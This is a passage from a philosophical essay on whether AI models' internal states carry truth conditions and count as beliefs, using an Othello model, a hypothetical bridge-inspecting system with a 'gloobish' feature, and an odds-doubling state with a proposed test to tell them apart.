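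Still, this evidence makes it less likely that most of a model's concepts are beyond human understanding. It is weaker evidence about whole beliefs, because a label like "John" has no truth condition, and we would still need to know what the model represents about John.

### A missing word, a missing concept and a missing truth condition

Sometimes English has no single word for a concept but can express it with a phrase. For example, "belongs to the player to move" gives the Othello model's state the right truth condition, and so would any single word people invented to replace it. The common view doesn't require the sentence that expresses a belief to be short.

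At other times people lack the concept, as the grandmasters did before their lessons. Suppose a system for inspecting bridges has a state that is active only for some bridges. These bridges fail more often than the others, but engineers can't see what else they have in common. The engineers call them "gloobish", a word borrowed from Cappelen and Dever.

Developers could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature this system detects". But if the system had been trained to detect rust, every rusty bridge would have been gloobish by this definition, even though the feature it now detects may have nothing to do with rust. The sentence "the North Bridge is gloobish" would therefore have a different truth condition from the system's internal state. It would be better to make "gloobish" the name of the feature itself and use the system only to identify that feature. The sentence would then be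 true exactly when the state is accurate, even before anyone understood the feature. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way, since deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more.

Until someone introduces a word for the concept, the system has no sentence to accept, so its state isn't an explicit belief and the common view doesn't cover it. The view is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't make it wrong.

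A state with no truth condition would be a counterexample to truth-conditional theories if it also functioned as a belief. For example, a state's only effect might be to double the odds that a model gives to the bridge being open. Odds of 1 to 1 would become 2 to 1, raising the probability from 0.5 to about 0.67, and odds of 9 to 1 would become 18 to 1, raising it from 0.9 to about 0.95. The state could be helpful or misleading, but "double the odds" is neither true nor false, whether or not the bridge is open.

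We can still report such a state in English, much as someone can report an "ouch" by saying "she is in pain". The report "The model has taken something as evidence that the bridge is open" is true or false depending on facts about the model, so the report has a truth condition even though the state itself does not.

A researcher could try to tell whether a state means that the bridge is open or only doubles the odds that it is by producing the state in two models, one that starts out with 0.5 confidence that the bridge is open and one that starts out with 0.9. If the state means that the bridge is open, and the models accept it, their confidence should end up close to 1 in both cases. If the state only doubles the odds, their confidence should end up at about 0.67 and 0.95 respectively. The result would be harder to interpret if the models treated the state like a claim from an unreliable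 source, because such a claim has a truth condition but still only shifts the odds.
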